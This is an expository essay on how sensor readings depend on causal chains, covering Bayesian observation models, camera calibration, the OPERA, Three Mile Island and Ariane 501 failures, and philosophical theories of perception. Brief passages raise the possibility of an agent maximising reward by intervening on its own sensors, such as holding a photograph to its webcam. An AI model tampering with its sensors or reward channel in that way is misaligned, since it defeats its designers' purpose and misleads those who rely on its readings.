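# What a Sensor Reading Means: The Causal Chain Behind an Agent's Observations

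## Readings, causes and interpretations

A sensor reading is a value that a measuring device gives its user, such as a temperature, a distance in metres, or the grid of numbers that makes up a digital image. Robots, thermostats and computer programs act on readings, and so do people when they look at a gauge. Engineers who build such systems and philosophers who ask how a signal or a thought can be about something have both had to work out how a reading comes to stand for a thing in the world. The usual answer is that the thing started a causal process that produced the reading.

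When a webcam is pointed at a strawberry, the computer connected to it receives only an array of numbers. "There is a strawberry" is a conclusion about one of the causes of those numbers, and a good photograph of a strawberry, held at the right distance from the lens, would produce much the same array. The AI safety researcher Yudkowsky (2016), in *Identifying causal goal concepts from sensory data*, used this example to show how hard it is to give a machine a goal about strawberries when it receives only pixels.

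### The chain behind a reading

The *reading* (or observation) is the value that arrives at the agent's input, before any interpretation. The *channel* is the whole physical and computational chain that produces the reading, and a *link* is one stage of it. The *target* is the feature of the world that people use the channel to detect, here whether a strawberry lies in front of the lens. The target depends partly on what people want from the device. For example, the presence of a strawberry becomes the target of a webcam sold for video calls only when someone decides to use the webcam to detect strawberries.

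As a graph, the chain looks like this:

strawberry → light → sensor chip → cable → software → reading

An arrow means that the state of the thing on its left helps determine the state of the thing on its right. More exactly, in *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026), each variable gets its value from a function, v ← f(parents, u), where the parents are the variables with arrows into it and u stands for background factors outside the model. The diagram shows which variables feed into which functions, but not the functions themselves. So the line above means that the strawberry affects the reading only through the light, but it doesn't specify how much redder a pixel gets when the fruit ripens.

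Each link also has causes that don't act through the strawberry. A lamp changes the light, and so does a photograph in front of the lens. Heat adds noise in the chip, a bent connector garbles the signal on the cable, and a new driver version or an intruder changes the software.

Robotics engineers build side arrows of this kind into their sensor models. *A Rigorously Bayesian Beam Model and an Adaptive Full Scan Model* (2014) deals with range finders, devices that measure the distance to an obstacle. For a sensor at position x in a mapped environment m, the probability of measuring a distance z is a weighted sum of four parts:

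P(z | x, m) = π₁ P_hit + π₂ P_occl + π₃ P_rand + π₄ P_max

P_hit covers the intended case, where the beam reached the object on the map, and P_occl covers the case where something else blocked it. P_rand is uniform over the whole measuring range and covers readings that can't be explained individually, such as phantom sonar echoes off walls or cross-talk between sensors. P_max puts all its weight on the maximum distance, because a failed sensor typically outputs that value.

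The *proximal* causes of a reading are close to the input, like the voltages on the cable, and the *distal* causes are further back in the causal chain, like the strawberry. Psychologists make the same distinction between the pattern of light on the eye and the object that a person sees. Yudkowsky's wording can be confusing because he calls the strawberry "a certain proximal cause" of the sensory data, but in the psychologists' terms it is a distal cause.

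To infer the strawberry from the array, someone has to assume, among other things, that the light came from the scene and not from a printed photo, that the chip responds as it did when the maker calibrated it, and that the software passes on the current frame and not an old one. These *channel assumptions* are the conditions that must hold for a reading to depend on the target in the expected way. People overlook them because they usually hold.

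*Causal Theories of Mental Content*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, uses tree rings as an example. Twelve rings in a stump mean that the tree lived for twelve years, but only if the weather was normal, since a tree may not grow enough in a very bad season to add a ring. A thirteen-year-old tree might therefore have only twelve rings, and recounting them carefully would not reveal the missing year.

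### From a reading to a probability

Even when a sensor works perfectly, its reading usually fits more than one state of the world. *Virtual Reality for Robots* (2019) describes a proximity sensor that outputs TRUE within five centimetres of a wall and FALSE everywhere else, so TRUE fits every position that close to any wall. The set of all states that would produce a given reading is the reading's *preimage*, and the sensor alone cannot distinguish between states in the same preimage. Noise makes preimages larger. In *From Virtual Reality to the Emerging Discipline of Perception Engineering*, LaValle, Center and colleagues (2024) describe a robot on a number line whose position sensor errs by up to one unit either way, so a reading of 7 fits any position from 6 to 8.

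A preimage lists what is possible without ranking it. For the ranking an agent needs an *observation model*, which gives the probability of each reading given each state of the world, written P(reading | state). This runs in the causal direction, from the world to the input. The agent wants the opposite, the probability of a state given the reading it has received, and Bayes' rule converts the one into the other:

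P(state | reading) = P(reading | state) × P(state) / P(reading)

P(state) is the prior, the probability of the state before the reading came in. P(reading) is the overall probability of getting that reading, added up over all the states that could produce it.

Suppose a strawberry detector outputs "yes" in 95% of cases with a strawberry and "no" in 95% of cases without one, and a strawberry is present 30% of the time. Out of 1,000 trials, 300 have a strawberry, and the detector outputs "yes" in 285 of them. It also outputs "yes" in 35 of the 700 trials without one. So 285 of the 320 "yes" readings are correct, or about 89%. This figure depends heavily on the prior probability of a strawberry. If a strawberry were present only 1% of the time, a "yes" from the same detector would be correct about 16% of the time.

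Bayes' rule is a theorem, so that step is not in dispute, but the 95% is a claim about the channel. Presumably someone measured it by running the detector on scenes with known contents, under particular lighting and with a particular software version. It applies to today's reading only if the channel still works as it did in those trials. The "yes" alone can't establish this, because a jammed detector can also output "yes".

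One approach is to include this doubt in the model. *Particle-Filter-Enabled Real-Time Sensor Fault Detection Without a Model of Faults* (2016) assigns each sensor a prior probability of reporting "in a valid, as-intended manner", and uses one distribution of readings for valid behaviour and another for faulty behaviour. If the strawberry detector has a 90% chance of working, and a faulty one always outputs "yes", the probability of a "yes" is 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 = 95.5% with a strawberry and 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 = 14.5% without. A positive reading then puts the probability of a strawberry at about 74%, down from 89%. If the detector is certainly stuck, the figure falls to the prior of 30%. But the 90% and the guess about how a faulty detector behaves are also claims about the channel, and someone has to supply them.

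An observation model can also be wrong when no part has broken. LaValle and colleagues distinguish the sensor model that an agent uses internally from the actual relation between the world and the sensor. One of their examples amounts to a robot that works out its position on a line from its distance to a tower, which its model places at zero. If somebody moves the tower by five units, the distance measurement is still accurate and every component works, but the robot's estimate of its position is off by five. LaValle and colleagues call this an *illusion*, meaning that the agent's internal state is plausible, because some state in its model would fit it, but does not correspond to the actual state of the world. The failed assumption concerned a landmark outside the robot, so a list of channel assumptions that covers only the robot's hardware would not include it.

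### Agents, reward and interventions

Agents act as well as observe. In this literature, an agent is just a rule that takes a history of readings, usually together with the agent's own past actions, and returns the next action. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, write the history as a₁e₁a₂e₂..., where each a is an action and each e is the *percept* that the environment sends back. The rule is the agent's *policy*. In *The Problem of Social Cost in Multi-Agent General Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the policy returns a probability for each possible action instead of a single choice, which makes little difference here. The definition does not require consciousness or much intelligence, so a thermostat's switching rule qualifies. For agents with bodies, the textbook chapter *Agents and Environments* places the sensors in the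 body and the policy's work in a separate controller, which receives percepts from the body and sends commands to it. A robot's camera is therefore outside the part of the robot that picks the actions. Wyeth and Hutter compare the standard formal picture to a person playing a video game, who watches and presses buttons from outside the game. They add that a real machine with general intelligence would have to take into account that it is inside its environment, where the laws of physics govern its computations; the same laws govern its cameras and cables.

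*Reward* is a number that the agent receives at each step and that its designers build or train it to make large. The word does not imply pleasure. For Wyeth and Hutter, a percept consists of an observation and a reward, and the agent's goal is to maximise the total reward over time, often with later rewards counting for less. The number can come from a game's score counter, a person with a button, or a program that examines a camera image for strawberries in a basket. Reward therefore reaches the agent through a channel, like any other reading, and that channel has its own assumptions and its own target (whatever the designers hoped to encourage). The formula for the agent's goal adds up the numbers that arrive and has no separate term for the target.

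An *intervention*, written do(Y = y), sets a variable from outside and so cuts it off from its usual causes. In the terms of Bareinboim and colleagues, it replaces the function that normally determines Y with a constant and leaves all the other functions alone; *Agent Incentives* (2021) describes the same operation as severing the links into the variable. Seeing a value and setting it can lead to opposite conclusions. Bareinboim and colleagues imagine a clinic whose physicians give treatment 0 to the oldest fifth of the patients and treatment 1 to everybody else. Age, on a scale from 0 to 1, also affects recovery: a patient recovers on treatment 0 if younger than 0.4, and on treatment 1 only if younger than, say, 0.3. In the clinic's records, nobody on treatment 0 recovers, while 37.5% of the patients on treatment 1 do. But if someone assigned the treatments without regard to age, 40% would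 recover on treatment 0 and 30% on treatment 1. The worse treatment looks better in the records because the treatment a patient received also carries information about their age, which an intervention removes.

A "yes" from the strawberry detector is evidence of a strawberry because a strawberry is normally among its causes. If someone forces the output to "yes", written do(reading = "yes"), the strawberry no longer affects the reading, and the probability of a strawberry stays at 30% however accurate the detector was before. Acting is a form of intervening, and an agent with a robot arm or access to its own software may be able to intervene on the links of its own channels.

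Two questions remain. How can the agent, or an engineer who inspects its inputs, justify concluding "strawberry" from an array of numbers, when the conclusion depends on assumptions about a causal chain that the array doesn't contain? And what happens to that conclusion when the interpreter can act on the chain, for instance by holding a photograph up to its own webcam?

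## The links of a camera channel, from light to software

A digital camera has about eight links between a strawberry and the array of numbers that a program receives. Each link turns an input into an output, but a different input, or a different condition inside the camera, could have produced the same output.

| Link | In → out | Channel assumption | Another way to get the same output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
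| Illumination and surface | Light from a lamp or the sun → reflected light | The lighting is the usual lighting | Dimmer light on a paler surface |
| Lens | Light from many directions → flat image on the chip | The lens is clean, in focus and aimed at the scene | A larger object further away |
| Photosites (the light-sensitive cells of the chip) | Photons → electrons | Light freed the electrons | Less light on a warmer chip |
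| Amplifier and converter | Electrons → whole number | Gain and offset have their calibrated values | Fewer electrons at a higher gain |
| Image processing and compression | Raw numbers → finished picture | The corrections suit the scene | Any raw image that rounds to the same picture |
| Cable or network | Bits → the same bits, a little later | The bits come from this camera, with a known delay | The same bits from another device |
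| Driver and buffer | Stream of frames → one frame | The frame is the newest one | An old frame of an unchanged scene |
| Program that reads the frame | Bytes → array of brightness values | The bytes are pixels in the order the programmer had in mind | Bytes that encode something else |

### From the scene to the chip

The light leaving a matt surface is roughly the light falling on it multiplied by the fraction the surface reflects. A surface that reflects 20% of 1,000 units of light sends out 200 units, and so does one that reflects 40% of 500 units, so the two give the same reading however good the camera is. The same multiplication applies separately at each wavelength, so a white plastic strawberry under a red lamp can look like a red one under a white lamp.

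A lens then flattens the scene. The height of an object's image on the chip is approximately the focal length times the object's height divided by its distance. With a focal length of 4 mm, a strawberry 3 cm tall and 30 cm away produces an image 0.4 mm tall, and so does a strawberry 30 cm tall on a poster 3 m away. A single still picture doesn't record distance, so anyone inferring the fruit's size must get the distance from something else, such as the known size of the plate next to it.

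### What one pixel value can mean

For the chip itself there is a simple formula:

value = min(maximum, k(qN + d) + b + noise)

N is the number of photons that hit the photosite during the exposure. The quantum efficiency q is the fraction of them that free an electron, and d is the number of "dark" electrons that appear without light, mainly because of heat. The gain k converts electrons into steps of the digital scale, and the offset b is a constant that camera makers add so that noise can't push dark pixels below zero. Apart from the ceiling, the formula follows the linear model in EMVA 1288, the European Machine Vision Association's standard for testing cameras (EMVA, 2021).

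With q = 0.6, N = 5,000, d = 0, k = 0.5 and b = 64, the photons free 3,000 electrons, the gain converts these to 1,500 steps, and the offset raises the value to 1,564. A photosite of 10 square micrometres collects about 5,000 photons in 10 milliseconds from green light at 1.8 microwatts per square centimetre. Light twice as strong would deliver the same number in half the time.

Going backwards from 1,564 to N is harder, because the formula has five unknowns and the reading supplies one number:

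| What has changed | N | q | d | k | b | Value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 5,000 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.5 | 64 | 1,564 |
| Light of a colour to which the chip responds half as well | 10,000 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.5 | 64 | 1,564 |
| Warmer chip | 4,500 | 0.6 | 300 | 0.5 | 64 | 1,564 |
| Gain set twice as high | 2,500 | 0.6 | 0 | 1.0 | 64 | 1,564 |
| Different offset | 4,000 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.5 | 364 | 1,564 |

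Noise adds further uncertainty. Photons free electrons at random, and the variance of the number of electrons equals its mean, so a mean of 3,000 electrons has a standard deviation of about 55, or 27 steps on the digital scale. Even if every constant is exactly right, a single reading of 1,564 only narrows N down to roughly 5,000 ± 90, and noise from the electronics widens the range further. Averaging over many exposures reduces this error but doesn't correct for a wrong gain or a warm chip, which shift every exposure in the same direction.

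A 12-bit converter can output 4,096 different values, from 0 to 4,095. With the constants above, the output reaches 4,095 when 0.3N + 64 = 4,095, or at about 13,400 photons. Every larger N gives the same reading, so a sheet of white paper at 14,000 photons and a lamp at a million both read 4,095. Far above the limit, the noise also disappears from the readings because the converter cuts off all the fluctuations, so ranking pixels by steadiness would put these first even though they no longer measure brightness.

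### From the chip to the program

Most colour cameras have a red, green or blue filter over each photosite, so each photosite measures only one colour. Software fills in the other two from neighbouring photosites, so two thirds of the colour values in the finished picture are estimates. A white-balance routine then rescales the three colours to compensate for the lighting, often based on the whole frame. If somebody lays a large red cloth next to the strawberry, the routine may reduce the red as if the lighting were reddish, which changes the pixel values of the unchanged strawberry.

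Rounding merges values that the chip recorded as different. A program that converts 12-bit values to 8 bits by dividing by 16 and dropping the remainder turns every value from 1,552 to 1,567 into 97. JPEG compression describes each block of 8 × 8 pixels as a sum of wave patterns and rounds the strength of each pattern. With a rounding step of 16, strengths of 41 and 55 both decode to 48. The usual settings round most coarsely where human eyes are least sensitive, so people rarely notice, but the lost detail may matter to a program that recognises strawberries by the fine texture of their seeds.

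The cable or network should deliver exactly the bits that went in. Senders usually attach a checksum, a short number computed from the data, and the receiver recomputes it to detect flipped bits. A matching checksum is good evidence that noise on the line didn't alter the frame. The frame may still have arrived late, and an intruder who replaces it can normally compute a new checksum to match.

At the software end, the driver stores frames in a buffer until a program reads one. If three frames are waiting and the camera takes 30 per second, the program gets a picture that is a tenth of a second old, and a robot moving at two metres per second is 20 cm from where it was when the picture was taken. If the driver hangs and keeps returning the same frame, the fault is easy to miss when nothing in the scene moves. It can usually be detected from the noise, which differs from frame to frame in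 a live picture.

The last link is the convention for byte order. A 12-bit value takes up two bytes, and some systems send the more significant byte first while others send the less significant one first. A program that assumes the wrong order reads 1,564 as 7,174. A range check would catch that error, because a 12-bit sensor can't produce 7,174. But it would miss the same error when 1,026 is read as 516, which is an ordinary pixel value.

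### How engineers test a link

Calibration establishes how an instrument's output relates to the quantity it is meant to measure. The procedure in the EMVA standard finds the constants of the chip's pixel formula one at a time. In the example, the average value with no light on the chip is 64, which is the offset plus the contribution of the dark electrons. Thermal dark electrons accumulate during the exposure, so dark pictures with different exposure times make it possible to separate their contribution from the offset.

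The tester then lights the chip evenly, without a lens, and takes two pictures at each of at least 50 exposure levels. Subtracting one picture of a pair from the other removes the fixed differences between pixels and leaves the noise. In the example, 5,000 photons raise the average by 1,500 steps and give a noise variance of 750, while 2,500 photons raise it by 750 steps and give a variance of 375. The ratio of variance to signal is 0.5 both times, which is the gain k. This works because the variance of the electron count equals its mean. If the mean is M electrons, the digital signal is kM and its variance is k²M, so dividing the variance by the signal gives k. Noise from the electronics adds a constant to the variance, so the tester fits a line to the variance plotted against the signal and takes its slope as k.

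Finding the quantum efficiency q, unlike the earlier measurements, requires knowing how many photons arrived, so the tester puts a calibrated photodiode, another light sensor, where the chip was. If the photodiode indicates 5,000 photons per pixel and the average rises by 1,500 steps, each photon is worth 0.3 steps, and dividing by the gain of 0.5 gives q = 0.6. EMVA puts the typical accuracy of such photodiodes at 3% to 5% and calls for recalibrating them at least every two years. With a 5% error, the true count could be anywhere from about 4,750 to 5,250 photons, a wider range than the noise in a single exposure produces.

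The photodiode has its own channel, which also had to be calibrated. National standards laboratories typically trace such devices back to a radiometer, which compares the heat from a beam of light with the heat from a measured electric current. Even the radiometer depends on a thermometer, an electrical standard and the assumption that its detector absorbs practically all of the light.

The philosopher Eran Tal distinguishes an instrument's reading, which he calls the *indication*, from the *measurement outcome*, the claim about the quantity that someone infers from the reading using a model of the instrument and its surroundings. In the camera example, 1,564 is the indication and "5,000 photons, give or take 5%" is the outcome. For Tal, calibrating means building and testing such models of both the instrument and the standard it is compared with, until their predictions agree within the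 stated uncertainties.

The EMVA standard lists the assumptions of its linear model, including that the signal grows in proportion to the number of photons and that the noise in one pixel is independent of the noise in the next. If a camera doesn't meet them, the standard calls the computed parameters "meaningless". The linear test therefore doesn't cover cameras that remove noise or sharpen edges before they output the picture. The results also hold only for the settings tested, so a different gain requires new measurements.

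Tal's view doesn't make calibration arbitrary, because a badly wrong model usually shows up as a curve where there should be a line, or as two methods that disagree. In practice, though, a calibration result is limited in the same way as the strawberry detector's 95%. It holds only for the links the tester included, on the day of the test.

### OPERA and the loose fibre

The OPERA experiment ran into the problem of the day of the test. OPERA was a detector in the underground Gran Sasso laboratory in Italy for neutrinos, particles that pass through rock almost unhindered. CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, sent it a beam of them from 730 km away. In September 2011 the OPERA physicists reported that the neutrinos seemed to travel 20 parts per million faster than light, arriving about 60 nanoseconds (billionths of a second) too early. Light travels 18 metres in that time, far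 more than the 20 cm uncertainty in the distance. The physicists had recorded more than 15,000 neutrino events, and according to CERN (2012) they had found no instrumental effect that could explain the result after months of checks.

The arrival times depended on a clock signal. A GPS receiver on the surface sent a pulse every millisecond through 8.3 km of optical fibre to an underground master clock, which set the detector's time. To convert detector time into surface time, the physicists had to know how long a pulse took to reach the master clock. They had measured this delay in 2006, by sending signals both ways through fibres, and again in 2007 with a portable atomic clock. Both methods gave 40,996 nanoseconds. The physicists assumed that this figure still held, but it no longer did.

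The corrected version of *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the OPERA detector in the CNGS beam* (Adam, Agafonova and colleagues, 2011) reports that an optical cable was not properly connected at the master clock, so less light reached the circuit that converts light pulses into electrical ones. The electrical signal rose more slowly and crossed the triggering threshold later, which brought the total delay to about 41,069 nanoseconds. The underground clock therefore ran 73 nanoseconds further behind than the physicists believed, and each neutrino got a timestamp that was 73 nanoseconds too early.

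A completely unplugged cable would have stopped the clock signal, and somebody would have noticed. This one still delivered a pulse every millisecond, with an extra delay that was stable for more than three years. The delay made the fibre useless for measuring the neutrinos' speed but didn't affect most of OPERA's work. The experiment's main purpose was to detect neutrinos changing from one type into another. For that, the physicists only had to pick out events in a window of 20 microseconds, nearly 300 times as long as the error.

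In October and November 2011, CERN repeated the experiment with pulses only three nanoseconds long, to remove any doubt about when the neutrinos had set out. The 20 neutrinos that OPERA detected again seemed too fast, and CERN announced that the test confirmed the accuracy of the timing. The test did rule out one source of error at the sending end, but the arrival times still came through the same fibre, so it could not rule out an error there.

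The physicists found the fault by repeating the two-way test of the fibre link in December 2011. The delay was 73 nanoseconds longer than in 2006, and by mid-February 2012 they had traced the difference to the connector. After they reconnected the cable properly, the delay fell to 40,994 nanoseconds. They also found that an oscillator in the master clock ran slightly fast, which made some timestamps up to 74 nanoseconds too late and partly cancelled the error from the connector.

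Repairing the connector didn't show when the fault began, so it was unclear whether the neutrino data from 2009 to 2011 were affected. Agafonova, Antonioli and colleagues (2012), in *Determination of a time-shift in the OPERA set-up using high energy horizontal muons*, dated the fault using muons from cosmic rays, which sometimes fly almost horizontally through OPERA and then through LVD, another detector about 160 metres away with its own clocks. *Some Considerations on Neutrinos and on the Measurement of their Velocity* (2013) gives a rate of only about two such muons a week, but the records from 2007 to 2012 contained 306. The apparent flight time between the detectors shifted by 73 ± 9 nanoseconds in August 2008 and shifted back in December 2011. This comparison assumes that LVD's clocks hadn't drifted, which the researchers checked by comparing its three clocks with one another.

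With both faults corrected, the neutrinos arrived 6.5 nanoseconds early, with uncertainties of about 7 nanoseconds from statistics and 8 from the instruments, so there was no evidence that they had travelled faster than light. *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the OPERA detector in the CNGS beam using the 2012 dedicated data* (2012) reports that a new run in May 2012 gave 0.6 nanoseconds, with an instrumental uncertainty of 3. The physicists had looked for faults because the original result contradicted a very well-tested theory. If the same fault had shifted a less surprising measurement, the wrong value might well have been published.

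### The valve light at Three Mile Island

At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, an indicator misled the operators even though it worked as designed, so recalibrating it would not have helped. On 28 March 1979, rising pressure opened a relief valve at the top of the pressurizer, the tank that controls the pressure of the reactor's cooling water. The valve failed to close when the pressure fell, and cooling water escaped through it. A light in the control room showed that the signal to close the valve had been sent, and the operators took this to mean that the valve was closed. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979), which investigated the accident for the US government, identified this as one reason they failed to recognise the leak.

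As a graph, the arrangement looked like this:

valve position ← command → light

The command affected both the valve and the light, but the valve had no effect on the light. The light was therefore evidence about the valve only as long as the valve obeyed the command, which it failed to do. The Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE) states in its summary of the accident that a "command to close" signal is "not an adequate proxy" for the valve's position. The same valve had stuck open a year earlier. The President's Commission found that the light was installed after that incident, but this response couldn't detect a stuck valve.

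The light looked the same whether the valve had closed or stuck open, so it gave no sign of a fault. Other instruments did react, but the operators didn't draw the right conclusion from them, and the control room made that hard to do. More than 100 alarms went off in the early stages, several instruments went off their scales, as a pixel does when it saturates at 4,095, and the printer that logged the alarms fell more than an hour and a half behind. The operators were also watching the water level in the pressurizer. They worried that the system was filling up completely, so they cut the emergency water supply from 1,000 gallons per minute to less than 100, when the core was actually losing water. The President's Commission concluded that without this cut the core would have escaped damage even with the valve stuck open.

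The leak lasted for more than two hours. Operators could have stopped it at any point by closing the block valve, a second valve on the same line, but the plant's emergency procedure didn't make clear that this was necessary. Operators at the Davis-Besse plant had closed theirs about 20 minutes after a similar failure in 1977. Investigators could reconstruct the sequence at Three Mile Island partly by luck, because the reactor's manufacturer had installed a data recorder for the start-up period and never removed it.

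Cameras have the same weakness on a smaller scale. The exposure time stored with a picture is often the time the software requested, and the shutter or chip may have used a different one. The EMVA test relies on the requested and actual times matching whenever it uses the exposure time to calculate the amount of light.

### Ariane 501 and the diagnostic data

On 4 June 1996 the first Ariane 5 rocket left its flight path, broke up and exploded about 40 seconds into its flight, at an altitude of about 3,700 metres, according to the Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *ARIANE 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996). ESA's *Ariane 501* (1996) reports that the rocket behaved normally for the first 36 seconds, until both of its inertial reference systems failed. These units work out the rocket's orientation and motion from built-in sensors and send the results to the main flight computer. One was active and the other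 was a backup.

Software in each unit converted a value related to the rocket's horizontal speed into a 16-bit integer, which can't exceed 32,767. The software came from Ariane 4, whose early trajectory kept the value small, and the programmers had not protected this conversion. On Ariane 5 the value was too large to convert, so each unit declared an error and shut down. The backup hit the error 72 milliseconds before the active unit did, so the flight computer had no working unit to switch to. The calculation served no purpose after lift-off. The "min" in the pixel formula prevents this kind of overflow by capping the value at the maximum. If the Ariane software had done the same, the units would probably have continued to send correct orientation data.

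Instead, the active unit sent a diagnostic bit pattern, meant to help engineers find the fault. The flight computer was programmed to treat whatever arrived in place of an orientation measurement as a real measurement, so it used these bits as flight data. They looked normal because any bit pattern of the right length decodes to some number, and this number described a rocket that had swung off course. The computer turned the engine nozzles as far as they would go to correct a deviation that didn't exist. This turned the rocket to an angle of more than 20 degrees to the airflow, and the aerodynamic forces tore off the boosters and triggered the self-destruct system.

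The investigators had better evidence than the engineers at OPERA or Three Mile Island did at first. According to a later account by BTW Media, they read the details of the error from memory recovered after the crash, found that the code was consistent with those details, and reproduced the failure by feeding the actual trajectory into a simulation. The same simulation could have been run before launch with the planned trajectory. ESA's *The Inquiry Board's Recommendations* calls for testing the complete system with realistic input data before every mission.

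Another recommendation is that no sensor should be allowed to stop sending "best-effort data". This would have prevented the crash, but it creates a similar problem because a damaged sensor's best guess arrives in the same format as a good measurement. The receiving program needs a separate signal of how much to trust the number, and that signal also comes from the damaged unit.

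## Which link of the chain a signal is about

The operators at Three Mile Island misread the valve light because they were wrong about what it was wired to. But even when everyone understands the wiring, a reading depends on many things. A visual experience of a strawberry depends on the retina, the light and the fruit, yet people say they see the strawberry, not their retinas. Philosophers of mind have long argued about what justifies that choice. Most of them wanted to explain thoughts and experiences, which nobody designed, and the answers change for a built sensor because its designer had a purpose for it.

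### The pillar and the mirror

Suppose it looks to someone as if there is a clock on the shelf. Grice (1961), in *The Causal Theory of Perception*, asked what else must be true for her to see a clock there. The presence of a clock isn't enough, because an expert might be stimulating her brain in a way that would produce the same impression if the shelf were empty. In Grice's other case, a man seems to see a pillar some way ahead of him, and there is such a pillar in that place. Unknown to him, a mirror stands between him and that pillar and reflects a second, similar one. Grice concluded that the man sees the second pillar, because the first, though it fits his experience, did nothing to produce it.

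An object has to be among the causes of an experience for someone to see it. This isn't enough, since the sun and the person's own eyes are also among the causes, even when the person doesn't see them. The philosopher H. H. Price had suggested excluding them on the grounds that a change in the sun affects everything a person sees, while a change in a clock affects only part of it. Grice gave a counterexample in which several objects are visible on a dark night, each lit by its own torch. Interfering with one torch changes the look of only one object, so by Price's test the person would see the torch, even if it is hidden.

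Grice's own solution was to point to examples. For Grice, to see an object is for it to cause the experience in the same kind of way that my hand, held up in good light, makes it look to me as if there is a hand. He left the description of that way as a "blank space" for specialists to fill in. He didn't want light waves in the definition, because people who know nothing about them use the word "see" perfectly well.

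A designer can apply Grice's method to a camera by pointing it at some strawberries and declaring that it should respond to things that affect it the way the strawberries do. The examples are objects in front of the lens, so they exclude the lens and the lamp. But the method gives no clear answer for a device that works very differently.

### Lewis's prosthetic eye and his censor

In *Veridical Hallucination and Prosthetic Vision* (1980), Lewis argued that the kind of process that produces visual experience doesn't matter to whether someone sees. His example is a prosthetic eye made of a small television camera on the head, a computer, and electrodes in the brain that produce visual experiences matching the scene. Almost nothing in it resembles the natural process, but Lewis thought it obvious that a blind person fitted with a good one would see.

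He contrasted the prosthetic eye with the case of another blind man, who has a light meter on his head. Whenever the scene in front of him is bright enough, the meter switches on electrodes that give him the experience of one particular landscape. By chance he is facing a landscape like that, so the scene causes an experience that matches it, but he doesn't see. If he turned to face a sunny car park, he would still experience the landscape, whereas the prosthetic eye would produce an experience of the car park.

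So for Lewis the test is how the experience would vary with the scene. There must be a large class of possible scenes, divided into many subclasses, such that

1. any scene in the class would cause an experience that closely matches it, and
2. scenes from different subclasses would cause different experiences.

The size of the class, the number of subclasses and the closeness of the match are all matters of degree, so there are borderline cases. A long run of correct experiences is neither necessary nor sufficient for seeing. If a prosthetic eye has a loose wire that touches its contact only once, the person sees for as long as the wire is touching.

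Changes in the scene must also cause the changes in the experience. In another of Lewis's cases, a man hallucinates at random while a computer predicts each hallucination from his brain states and projects a matching picture onto a screen in front of him. The picture matches the experience perfectly, but the earlier brain state causes both. The valve light had the same structure, with the command as the common cause.

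In Lewis's hardest case, a person's eye works normally and the scene causes a matching experience, but a censor stands by to produce that same experience if the scene were any different. Since the scene already matches, the censor does nothing. Lewis concluded that the person doesn't see, because she has no ability to tell one scene from another.

Le Catt (1982), in *Censored Vision*, disagreed. (Philosophers generally take "Bruce Le Catt" to be a pen name of Lewis's.) He divided the process into steps. A different scene would have produced a different signal in, say, the optic nerve. And if the nerve signal alone had been different, after the censor had checked the scene and decided to stay idle, the experience would have been different too. Each step depends on the one before, even though the experience doesn't depend on the scene. Le Catt counted this *stepwise dependence* as enough for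 seeing. The more recent *Perception as Controlled Hallucination* also departs from Lewis's test, arguing that perception requires a cause that produces the experience rather than one that merely makes a difference to it.

I think the two verdicts answer different questions. A security camera could be fitted with a device that plays an old recording of an empty hall as soon as anybody walks in. Right now the hall is empty and the picture is live, so Le Catt is right about where the picture came from. But the guard would see a picture of an empty hall whether or not anybody was there, so he can't use it to find out whether the hall is empty. Lewis's question matters more to anyone who has to act on a reading.

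Neither version explains why the experience is about the scene, though. The experience varies with the image on the retina at least as reliably as with the strawberry, and Lewis simply wrote "the scene before the eyes" into his condition. He justifies this by saying that the content of an experience is roughly the content of the belief it tends to produce, and that people form beliefs about fruit more often than about retinas. A camera has no beliefs, so on this account the content of a built sensor's reading would have to come from the beliefs of its designer or user.

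### Dretske's voltmeter

Dretske wanted an account that would apply to gauges and nerve cells without relying on anybody's beliefs. Dretske (1983), in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, summarises the theory from his 1981 book. A signal r carries the information that s is F if and only if

P(s is F | r, k) = 1, while P(s is F | k) < 1

A signal carries the information that something at the source has a certain property only if, given the signal and what the receiver already knows, the probability that it has that property is 1. For example, a fuel gauge carries the information that there is petrol in the tank only if the probability of petrol, given the pointer's position and the receiver's prior knowledge, is 1. By this definition, there is no false information. A gauge stuck at "half" above an empty tank carries no information about petrol.

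The connection must also be lawful, not coincidental. A thermometer that reads 72°F carries information about the room it hangs in, but not about a neighbour's room that happens to be equally warm, because the neighbour's room could have been colder without changing the reading.

A probability of 1 is a very strict requirement. The strawberry detector whose "yes" was correct 89% of the time would not carry the information that there is a strawberry. Dretske sets the requirement this high partly to preserve what he calls the *xerox principle*: if C carries the information that B, and B carries the information that A, then C carries the information that A, just as a copy of a copy still shows the original. The principle would fail with a threshold of 0.9, because two links with probabilities of 0.91 would each pass, but the probability across both could be as low as 0.83. Suppes, in *Probability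 and information*, considers the requirement a mistake, though not one that ruins the theory. Engineering practice is closer to Suppes's view, since an observation model can use any probability.

Dretske uses a measuring instrument with a pointer, such as a voltmeter, to explain how a real instrument's reading can give a measured value a probability of 1. The instrument's spring could weaken, the resistance of its leads could change, or a prankster could interfere. If all of these count as possibilities, the pointer carries no information about the voltage. Dretske answers that we can speak of information only within a framework of stable conditions, which he calls *channel conditions*. He assigns variations in these conditions a probability of zero.

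Suppose the pointer responds to electric current, and the meter and its leads together have a resistance of 1,000 ohms. Ten volts then drive a current of 10 milliamperes, so the maker prints "10 V" at that point on the scale. If corrosion adds 250 ohms to the leads, it takes 12.5 volts to move the pointer to the same place. The pointer's position determines only the ratio of voltage to resistance, so it indicates the voltage only if the resistance stays at 1,000 ohms. If someone instead connects a battery known to supply 10 volts, the pointer indicates the resistance. A current of 8 milliamperes would then mean a total of 1,250 ohms, so the leads would have gained 250. Simple ohmmeters work this way.

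Dretske admits that there is "a certain arbitrary or pragmatic element" in what counts as stable enough. He compares it to calling a refrigerator empty, which requires not counting dust and air molecules as things. We partly choose the standard, but a refrigerator with a ham in it still isn't empty in the ordinary sense. Similarly, the OPERA physicists could treat the delay in their fibre as fixed, but it still grew. Channel conditions in Dretske's sense have to hold, whereas the channel assumptions in the earlier sections are what an interpreter relies on, and they may be false.

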